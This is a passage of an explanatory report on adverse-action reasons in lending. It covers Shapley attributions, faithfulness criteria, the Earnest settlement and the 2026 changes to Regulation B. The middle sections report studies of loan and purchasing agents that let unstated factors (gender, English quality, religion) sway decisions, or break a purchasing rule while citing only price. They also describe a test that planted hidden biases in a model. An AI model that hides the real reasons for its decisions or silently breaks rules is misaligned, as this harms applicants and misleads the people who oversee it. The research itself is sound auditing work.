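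A traditional scorecard adds points for each factor, which makes the principal reasons easy to find. The comments to Regulation B describe one acceptable method, which is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the passing mark. If those people average 40 points for debts and 25 for length of residence, and the applicant has 15 and 20, her shortfalls are 25 and 5, so debts are the first reason.

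Many newer models have no separate points for each factor, because the effect of an applicant's high debt ratio may depend on her payment history. A standard way to measure each factor's contribution in such models is the baseline Shapley value. It starts from a reference applicant who was approved, replaces that person's details with hers one factor at a time, and records how much each replacement raises the estimated risk. These amounts depend on the order of the replacements, so the method averages them over every possible order. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using it for adverse action notices, and the bank later applied for a patent.

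Here is a small example with two factors, where a higher score means more risk.

| Application | Risk score |
|---|---|
| Reference applicant's debts and payment history | 0 |
| Her debts, reference applicant's payment history | 1.0 |
| Reference applicant's debts, her payment history | 0.6 |
| Her debts and payment history | 3.0 |

If her debts go in first, they add 1.0 and her payment history then adds 2.0. If her payment history goes in first, it adds 0.6 and her debts then add 2.4. On average, her debts add (1.0 + 2.4) ÷ 2, or 1.7, and her payment history adds 1.3, which together make up the whole gap of 3.0. A notice with only one reason would list her debts because their share is larger.

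The arithmetic is exact, but the answer depends on the choice of reference applicant. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured this effect in simulated credit data. In each of five simulations, they ranked the reasons for declining each of 400 applicants by comparing the applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed. They then repeated the ranking using the 50 narrowly passing people whose records most resembled the declined applicant's. The leading reason changed for 32 percent of applicants, although the model and applications were the same. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula changed the leading reason for only about 7 percent.

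One applicant in the simulation had an account at least 90 days overdue and was using 53 percent of the available credit on revolving accounts such as credit cards.

| | Broad comparison group | Similar comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Group's average use of available credit | 53% | 27% |
| Late payments' share of the score gap | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Revolving credit's share of the score gap | −0.07 | 1.14 |
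| Total score gap | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The broad group used as much of its credit as the applicant did, so credit use explained none of the gap. Everyone in the similar group had also paid late, which left credit use as the main difference. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was especially large.

Neither reason is false, but a lender that chose its comparison group after seeing the results could disclose whichever reason it preferred. It should therefore fix the group in advance and record the choice. The lender also has to decide how to word the reason, because "revolving credit" here covers the balance, the limit and the ratio between them, and the method doesn't show which of the three to name in the notice.

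### Three criteria that prefer three explanations

A lender that follows the examiners' direction to validate its reasons needs a test of whether an explanation is faithful. Researchers have proposed many, and they can conflict. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega illustrate the conflict with three:

- Infidelity measures how badly the weights in the explanation predict the change in the model's score when the inputs change.
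- Sufficiency measures how much of the score remains when the model keeps only the factors that the explanation names.
- Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when the model loses those factors.

The example is an abstract model with four factors and a score of 20. Removing one factor at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three competing explanations each give every factor a weight and list the two factors with the highest weights.

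| Factors named | Infidelity (lower is better) | Score with only those factors (higher is better) | Fall in score without them (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 7 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 6 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each criterion. The top explanation has exactly the right weights (12, 3, 2 and 1), but the two factors it names produce almost none of the score by themselves. Factor 1 matters a great deal, but only in combination with the others. The example shows that the criteria can conflict, but not how often they do in real credit models.

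Shanklin and colleagues conclude that no criterion for faithfulness is correct for every purpose, because "faithful" doesn't specify what an explanation means. A list of reasons could mean that the denial depended on those factors, or that they were enough to cause it. A lender has to decide which of these its notice means and justify the choice by the notice's form, the rules on its content, and what applicants need it for.

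One example is a credit denial in which a short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

| Factor | Baseline Shapley share | Fall in risk if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
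| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries under the Shapley ranking, but credit history and credit use under a ranking by single improvements. The two notices share no reasons. If the credit bureau had misreported the applicant's credit use, the Shapley notice would not prompt her to check the entry that mattered most.

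Ranking factors by the effect of improving one at a time can also fail. Suppose a model adds a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Improving only one leaves the penalty in place, so both factors get a score of zero.

Shanklin and colleagues firmly advise using a reference applicant close to the approval cutoff. A denied applicant needs to know where she fell short of qualifying, and the comments to Regulation B describe a similar comparison. The Wells Fargo researchers' method permits this choice, although their illustration used a much stronger applicant. Shanklin and colleagues also set out the competing considerations for handling factors that act together, but they leave users to choose an approach they can justify.

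A lender can avoid some of the conflict. In this case, a notice with four reasons would name all four factors, and the comments to Regulation B describe up to four as useful. Once the lender has fixed the reference group and the ranking rule, a program can also check a rubric's accuracy item by recomputing the ranking and comparing it with the letter.

### When the reasoning is generated text

A language-model agent doesn't produce a score that an analyst can divide among the factors. It generates both its reasoning and its decision as text. The reasoning may well have helped produce the decision, but it can still leave out a factor that influenced the decision.

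Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for such omissions in loan decisions. They gave seven models 2,500 synthetic applications. Another language model had read a small sample of them and proposed factors that might matter, such as the applicant's gender or writing style. For each factor, the researchers made two versions of an application that differed, as far as possible, only in that factor, and counted the pairs in which the decision changed. Some decisions change by chance, so a factor qualified only if the changes favored one version significantly more often than the other. The model also had to leave the factor largely unmentioned, citing it as a reason in no more than 30 percent of the changed pairs.

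Every one of the seven models had at least one such factor in its loan decisions.

| Unmentioned factor | Models affected | Difference in approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Female applicant | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 points higher |
| Good English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 points higher |
| Formal tone | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 points higher |
| Minority religion | 1 | 3.7 points higher |

The religion effect appeared in Claude Sonnet 4. In one pair of applications with identical finances, a single sentence about the applicant's religion changed the decision, though the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination on that ground. The model's reasoning treated the debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one application and as outweighed by good credit in the other. A notice based on the rejected application would cite the ratio, and a judge would pass it because the reason is specific and appears in the model's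 reasoning.

These effects are small, and all seven models date from 2025. The effects are also hard to attribute with certainty, because changing a name to signal ethnicity may signal something else as well. The researchers discarded 42 percent of the candidate factors because the edits seemed to change too much. Some unmentioned factors might also be legitimate. Still, the result fits earlier work by Karvonen and Marks, who in 2025 tested factors they chose by hand and found gender and race effects of 6 to 12 points in hiring decisions. On the same résumés, Arcuschin and colleagues found effects of 3 to 5 points in the same direction.

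QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, left as many factors unmentioned in its loan decisions as a related model without that training. Grok 4.1 Fast often remarked on applicants' demographics, in one case calling them "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Such a remark shows that the model registered the demographics, but only a test can show whether they affected the decision.

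### Agents that break a rule and mention it

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, August 2026) gives a more favorable picture. The researchers had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. The models' instructions mentioned an environmental regulation on purchases over $1,000, but suppliers with the relevant certificate cost nearly twice as much as the others. The researchers varied the wording of the rule, the fines and the pressure from staff, and collected 6,743 cases in which an agent recommended an uncertified supplier.

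In 96 percent of these cases, the agent mentioned the regulation in its stated reasoning. Usually it acknowledged the rule and explained why it was setting it aside. In the other 4 percent, it justified the choice only by price, quality or delivery time, so a reviewer who read only the reasoning would see no sign of a violation.

The average combines conditions with very different results. When nobody put extra pressure on the agent, the silent share ranged from 7 to 27 percent, depending on the model. It was between 0 and 5 percent when an employee pushed for the cheaper supplier and the company had given no instruction to resist such requests. Perhaps the pressure brought the rule into the conversation, so the agent had to address it. A loan agent working through a queue of applications is closer to the condition without extra pressure.

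A model's silent share also had little relation to how often it broke the rule. Mistral Small and Llama 4 Maverick ranked second and third of the twelve for compliance, but Mistral Small had the highest silent share overall, at 7.4 percent, and Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest, at 1.6 percent. A bank that picks the most compliant agent may therefore get one whose few violations are harder to find.

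The 96 percent figure doesn't measure faithfulness, because Okamoto and colleagues classified what the reasoning mentioned and didn't test whether the stated excuse was the real cause. The rule was also written in the agent's instructions, whereas nobody asked the agent to weigh a factor like tone of writing. The loan experiment searched for unmentioned factors but didn't estimate how many explanations were unfaithful. Neither study gives the share of a lender's denial letters that state a false principal reason, which is the figure a lender would most want.

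### A correct reason and a second denial

Even a true reason can mislead an applicant about what to change. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for public housing. The family's assets exceed the $100,000 limit, and it also owns a suitable home. Either fact bars admission. A language model's explanation of the denial was true and cited the right regulation, but it mentioned only the assets. If the family reduced its assets and reapplied, the agency would still refuse it because of the home.

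Arunkumar V tested 20 models on seven sets of rules, three for public benefits and four for access to computer systems. An explanation counted as useful if changing the facts it cited, but not the request, could reverse the denial. In six of the seven rule sets, citing one correct reason almost never met this test when several independent reasons applied. The leading commercial models gave useful explanations for 92 to 99 percent of denials with multiple reasons, and small open models did so for 23 to 70 percent. Performance fell as the number of independent reasons grew.

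The experiment also shows how much the wording of a rubric matters. Three judge models received the rules, the case and an explanation. When asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84 to 89 percent of explanations one of the top two ratings, and those ratings barely distinguished useful explanations from useless ones. GPT-6 Luna, the strongest judge, ranked a useful explanation above a useless one 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When it was asked whether acting on the explanation would work, this rose to 97 percent. The weakest judge reached only 67 percent on the same question, so a bank would need to check its own judge first.

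Suppose a bank rejects anyone with a debt ratio above 45 percent and anyone with less than a year at their address, and an applicant fails both tests. If the denial letter names only her debts, she may spend months paying them down and then be denied again. Regulation B prohibits that letter because a lender may not leave out a principal reason. But if she failed six separate limits, a letter listing four of them would follow the guidance in the regulation's official commentary, and she would still be denied after fixing all four.

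The regulation also doesn't require advice. A bank that wants to offer advice should check whether the specific changes its letter proposes would work. When 13 models wrote directly to the person refused, the changes they suggested would have worked in only 8 to 56 percent of explanations. Asking the models for every rule that caused the denial helped much more than asking what the person should change, but it also made explanations longer and, for most of the small models, less precise.

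### Testing reasons by changing the application

Despite these findings, a bank that controls its agent can still test whether a stated reason is the real one by changing a fact in an application and running the decision again. Birch could lower the woman's debt ratio to 35 percent, see that its model still rejects her, and conclude that its letter gives the wrong reason. Replaying the decision from its log would repeat the process without showing what caused the result. Rerunning the decision with a changed fact also differs from the changed-fact tests for judges, because the decision-maker has to respond to the change.

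The main difficulty is the number of runs required. An agent may decide the same application differently on different attempts, so one reversal proves little. Testing five factors with 20 attempts each, plus 20 on the original application, takes 120 runs for one denial. Detecting small effects across many applicants takes far more. Arcuschin and colleagues needed up to 5,000 decisions for each factor, at two per application, although stopping early when the result was clear saved about a third of the total. A bank could run these tests before launching an agent and on a sample of live denials, but probably not for every denial letter.

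Changing one fact at a time can miss the real reasons when two or more of them would each cause a denial alone. If an applicant's debts and short residence both bar the loan, correcting either one leaves the denial in place, and a careless tester would conclude that neither mattered. The tester has to change both together. Ten factors make 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations. A scoring model can process all of them in moments, but an agent that reads a long file cannot.

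Some edits produce an impossible applicant, such as one whose card balance and limit no longer match the stated credit utilization. The agent's response to such a file may reveal little about how it treats real applications. The test also covers only the factors someone thought to change.

A bank can measure how often its test misses hidden biases by planting known ones in a model. Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favor or penalize certain factors and, in half of the 80 cases, to keep this out of its reasoning. Their method found 34 of the 40 hidden biases and wrongly flagged none of the 40 that the model stated openly. That is a good result for an automatic search, but because the method missed six, finding nothing would not prove that an agent uses no hidden factors.

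### Making the reasons true by construction

Alder's approach avoids having to discover the reasons afterward. An agent can read an applicant's pay slips and bank statements and fill in a form with her income, debts and length of residence. Code then applies the bank's limits, records which ones she failed, and selects the matching reasons. Since the code makes the decision, the recorded failures are the actual causes of the decision. Arunkumar V recommends building explanations of eligibility decisions from the decision function in this way.

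The bank should also use a template with fixed wording for the reasons, so that none is dropped. When Arunkumar V gave three small models the complete list of reasons and asked them only to write the explanation, about 5 percent of the explanations still failed the usefulness test.

With fixed limits, the bank gives up the judgment it might have wanted an agent for. A fixed limit can't account for freelance income that nobody anticipated or a gap in employment because of illness. If an underwriter or agent may override the limits in such cases, the reasons given for the override are again the underwriter's or agent's account of the decision, and the bank has to test them as before.

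A less rigid option is to have a language model assess a few broad factors and a formula combine them. *IDEA* (2026) does this with explicit weights. In its credit example, the largest are 1.82 for stable employment and 1.67 for an acceptable debt ratio, with smaller weights for credit history and collateral. A lender can see from the weights which factors counted. But the formula also adds 0.62 when employment and the debt ratio are both good, so someone must still decide how to divide that amount between them when ranking the reasons.

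A more serious problem is that the formula relies on the agent's assessments, which may be wrong. *IDEA* identifies inferring the factors as its main bottleneck. Suppose the agent is more likely to mark employment as unstable when an application contains clumsy English. The formula then lowers the score because of employment. The notice correctly cites employment as the formula's reason, but omits that the applicant's English affected the employment assessment.

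If the quality of an applicant's English affects how the agent fills in the form, the bank can detect this more easily than a bias in the final decision. It can give the agent two versions of an application that differ only in the quality of the English and compare the completed forms. Income, debts and employment should be the same in both. If the employment field differs, the tester can see it immediately, even if the decision is the same.

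## The Earnest settlement: discrimination that no single decision shows

A lender can give every rejected applicant a true, specific reason and still break discrimination law, because its rules may treat groups of people differently. Massachusetts accused Earnest Operations, a student loan company, of using such rules, among other things. In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the state's Attorney General described the case as one about AI underwriting. Earnest denies the allegations, and no court tested them.

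### What Massachusetts alleged

The settlement document, the *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, uses "artificial intelligence" to mean any algorithmic tool that helps automate underwriting. The model behind the main discrimination claim was a scorecard whose variables and weights people had chosen.

Until September 2017, Earnest's scorecard for refinancing student loans included the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which a school's former students default on their loans. An applicant who had never missed a payment could lose points because other people from the same school had defaulted. The office alleged that this penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants, in both approvals and loan terms. The settlement document doesn't include approval rates, so outsiders can't tell how large the difference was.

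Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could also override the model, although written policy required a senior officer or committee to approve exceptions. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no instructions for weighing them. An underwriter could, for instance, offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. Some applicants with similar finances got different results. The office alleged that Earnest then designed its model for new student loans at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions.

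The office also alleged that, until June 2023, Earnest had a fixed rule that automatically rejected anyone without at least a green card, before the person could submit a full application and without assessing ability to repay. According to the office, this created a risk of disparate outcomes by national origin.

Earnest's denial notices could also give the wrong reason. Employees who rejected an application by hand chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu lacked some of the educational factors that the models used, such as school rank and degree type. If the real reason was missing, employees picked a different one. Earnest also used a model to generate reasons. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the underwriting model had rejected the applicant, without being able to see how it had reached its result.

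Finally, the office alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. Company policy required written certification that each new underwriting criterion complied with fair-lending policy, but the compliance officer never received any.

### What one letter could have revealed

| Allegation | What it concerns | What a judge could catch from one letter | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
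| School default rates hurt Black and Hispanic applicants | Group outcomes | Nothing | Scores and decisions for all applicants, by group |
| Similar applicants got different results | Underwriters' discretion | Nothing | Files of comparable applicants |
| Automatic denial without a green card | Fixed rule | The ground for denial, if the letter named it | The rule itself |
| Vague reasons | Denial notice | The violation | The letter |
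| Wrong reasons | Denial notice | Nothing | The decision record and the menu |
| No testing for disparate impact | Internal controls | Nothing | Test reports, or their absence |

The judge can fully assess only the vague reasons. A letter that gave "immigration status" as the reason would be specific and true, so it would pass a rubric for the notice requirements. A judge asked about discrimination might flag the phrase, but it couldn't tell whether Earnest had also looked at the applicant's finances.

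Earnest could have found the faulty menu before sending its first notice by having a program compare the factors in the model with the reasons in the menu. If the model uses school rank and the menu has no entry for it, some applicant will eventually get a wrong reason.

### What Earnest must now do

Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and to stop using school rank, the Cohort Default Rate and the green-card rule. The settlement also bars it from asking applicants for access to their social media accounts.

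Most of Earnest's other duties concern testing and recordkeeping. It must test its underwriting models and automatic denial rules for fair lending every year and after certain events, which may include a model update, a credible employee complaint or a change in regulatory guidance. For each applicant, it must keep the model's inputs and prediction, how it used the prediction, the decision, the price and any later repayment history. It must keep documentation of its underwriting decisions for four years, while Regulation B requires lenders to keep application records for 25 months. Earnest must first conduct an internal review, make corrections and write a report, then report to the state annually for three years.

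For denial notices, Earnest must have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models, whose workings a person can follow, and that every reason on every notice can be validated. The CFPB's examiners had asked auto lenders to validate only the process that produced their reasons. A language-model agent would have trouble meeting Earnest's standard if it made the credit decision itself instead of leaving it to code.

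### A perfect score and an 18-point gap

Suppose a student loan company gets 1,000 applications from each of two groups. It rejects people whose debts are too high, then rejects any remaining applicants whose school has a high default rate.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Denied because of debts | 300 | 300 |
| Denied because of school's default rate | 100 | 280 |
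| Approved | 600 | 420 |

The company sends 980 denial letters. Each arrives on time, contains every required element and states the actual reason. The compliance reconstruction score is 980 ÷ 980, or 1.00, and a lawyer reading the letters would agree with the judge on all of them. Yet the company approved 60 percent of Group A and 42 percent of Group B. Without the school rule, it would have approved 70 percent of each group.

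Analysts often screen for such gaps with the four-fifths rule. As *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) describes it, each protected group's approval rate should be at least 80 percent of the rate for the group with the most approvals. Here the ratio is 42 ÷ 60, or 70 percent, so the company would need 480 approvals in Group B to meet the guideline.

Falling short doesn't prove disparate impact. The company could argue that a school's default rate helps predict whether an applicant will repay. A challenger could answer that the applicant's own payment history predicts repayment just as well while producing a smaller gap between groups. Settling that argument requires repayment data, which denial letters don't contain.

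The company's rule never mentions group membership, so removing that information from the applications would change nothing. Similarly, *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* compared lending models and found that a model ignoring protected characteristics met the four-fifths guideline for gender but not for race.

Disparate treatment can be just as invisible in the letters. If underwriters deliberately waived the school rule only for Group A, the letters to Group B would still give the rule the company applied to them.

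### Regulation B drops the effects test

When Massachusetts settled with Earnest in July 2025, Regulation B still contained the effects test. President Trump had already ordered agencies to review rules that impose disparate-impact liability, and three federal regulators of banks and credit unions then adjusted their fair-lending supervision, according to Hinshaw & Culbertson's *The CFPB's Proposed Disparate Impact Amendments to Regulation B*. In November 2025, the CFPB proposed removing disparate-impact liability from Regulation B. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that the agency received about 64,500 comments and acknowledged that most commenters opposed the rule. The CFPB adopted the proposal largely unchanged, effective July 21, 2026.

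Besides removing the effects test, the rule narrows the ban on discouraging applicants. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that the ban now focuses on statements of intent to discriminate rather than on negative impressions or encouragement aimed at particular groups. The earlier ban prohibited lenders from avoiding Black communities when they opened branches or advertised, for example, according to the National Consumer Law Center's announcement of the October lawsuit.

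The rule's third subject is special purpose credit programs, which lenders use to help disadvantaged groups or meet particular social needs. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to define who qualifies. The CFPB also withdrew its 2020 guidance on designing these programs, calling it "now outdated", according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*.

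The CFPB argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits only intentional discrimination. One supporting point, noted in Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*, is that the Supreme Court has never held that every antidiscrimination law allows disparate-impact claims. However, Regulation B recognized the effects test for decades, and opponents argue that Congress intended the Act to cover discriminatory effects. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, the CFPB may well prevail at the Supreme Court, because the Act lacks the wording that typically supports disparate-impact claims.

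Intentional discrimination remains illegal. That includes the waivers in the example, and it would include a school rule that a lender adopted to exclude Black applicants. If the lender had no such purpose, federal enforcement of the Act no longer covers the 18-point gap.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest's use of school default rates violated the federal Act and, separately, that it was an unfair practice under the state's consumer protection law. The CFPB's rule would now be an obstacle to the federal claim, but not to the state claim, which doesn't depend on it. The rule also wouldn't weaken the claims about inaccurate notices.

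### Two lawsuits over the federal rule

On May 27, 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued the CFPB in federal court in Washington. Two of them, BLDS and SolasAI, sell statistical analysis, software and other help with fair-lending compliance (Mayer Brown, 2026), so they have a commercial interest in the effects test as well as a legal argument for it. The plaintiffs claim that the CFPB misread the Act, exceeded its authority and failed to follow required procedures. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), they also claim that the rule is invalid because of how the agency's acting director was appointed.

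The plaintiffs didn't ask for a preliminary injunction, which could have kept the rule from taking effect while the case continued. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the parties will file written arguments until January 12, 2027, and expects the loser to appeal.

The National Urban League sued in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29, challenging all three changes. Neither court had issued a reported ruling by early December, so lenders have to follow the amended regulation for now. The two courts could reach different conclusions.

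### The states keep their own rules

The CFPB and the Federal Trade Commission no longer enforce disparate-impact claims, so more of that enforcement falls to the states. Massachusetts told companies in 2024 that its existing consumer protection and antidiscrimination laws apply to AI.

In December 2025, New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact regulation that covers home lending, employment and housing, among other areas. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on September 3, 2026. According to the association, as summarized in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026), a challenger can rely on national, state or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and needn't show that the gap is large or statistically significant. The association also says the lender has to prove that it had no less discriminatory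 way to reach its goal.

If that description is right, a New Jersey mortgage lender can't treat the four-fifths guideline as a safe harbor, because a much smaller gap could support a claim. The association argues that the regulation pushes lenders toward considering race, which federal law forbids, and violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. No judge had ruled on the suit when Romero reported it.

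California's legislature had passed its enforcement bill by early September, but a lender should confirm that it became law before adding it to a California rubric.

### A date and a jurisdiction for every rubric

The same lending practice can therefore be judged differently depending on when and where the lender used it. The table shows the results under four sets of rules for a lender whose approval rates differ by 18 points because of a neutral rule, with no intent to discriminate.

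| Loan and date | Governing rule | Verdict on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Student loan, June 2026 | Regulation B with the effects test | Possible violation; examine the justification |
| Student loan, August 2026 | Amended Regulation B | No violation |
| Student loan in Massachusetts, August 2026 | State consumer protection law, as applied to Earnest | Possible violation |
| Mortgage in New Jersey, August 2026 | State disparate-impact regulation | Possible violation; the lender must defend the practice |

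An amendment to Regulation B can change a lender's compliance score even if the lender's behavior stays the same. Suppose an evaluator reviewed 20 of a bank's lending rules in June and failed four solely because of the effects test, giving the bank a score of 0.80. Under the amended regulation, the same rules would score 1.00. Reporting this as an improvement in the bank's lending would mislead readers.

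The amendments can also lower scores. A for-profit lender's program for women who own businesses might have passed in June, but a new program that used sex to decide who qualifies would fail in August. The amendments didn't change the requirements for denial notices, so those checks stay the same. An evaluator should therefore date each item separately and record the state, the type of loan and the version of the rule.

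The evaluator should also keep the applications, outcomes and group data behind the score. If a court strikes down the CFPB's rule, the bank may need to examine its August loans under the effects test, which it can't do from a saved score of 1.00 alone.

Group data may be the hardest part to get, because Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking car and student loan applicants about their race. Analysts usually estimate race from names and addresses instead, and errors in those estimates can hide or exaggerate a gap between groups.

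### Whether fairness can wait for a later benchmark

Srinivasan anticipated the objection that LongHorizon-Bench leaves out fairness, and replied that fairness is a separate axis, measured across a population, and that later versions of the benchmark can add it.

The reply is sound for disparate impact. A better judge or a longer rubric would still correctly pass all 980 letters in the example. LongHorizon-Bench also has only five loan cases. An evaluator would need about 120 applicants in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap as large as 60 percent versus 42 percent at the usual level of statistical significance. Detecting a gap of 60 percent versus 55 percent would take about 1,500 in each group.

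Generating more cases with Srinivasan's method wouldn't be enough, because whoever writes the cases chooses the decision first and then writes documents to fit it. They would also decide which group attended which schools, and the measured gap would depend largely on those choices. A useful test needs real applications or a synthetic population that closely resembles them.

Srinivasan could already have tested for disparate treatment with the paired-application test that Arcuschin and colleagues used, changing only the applicant's sex or another protected characteristic in each loan file. Five pairs would miss small effects, but they might reveal a strong bias in an agent.

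Leaving fairness for later also makes "compliance" too broad a name for the score. A bank manager who sees 1.00 may conclude that the agent complies with Regulation B, when the judge has considered only what the agent wrote about each denial. Calling the score "notice compliance" and printing approval rates by group beside it would make that mistake less likely.
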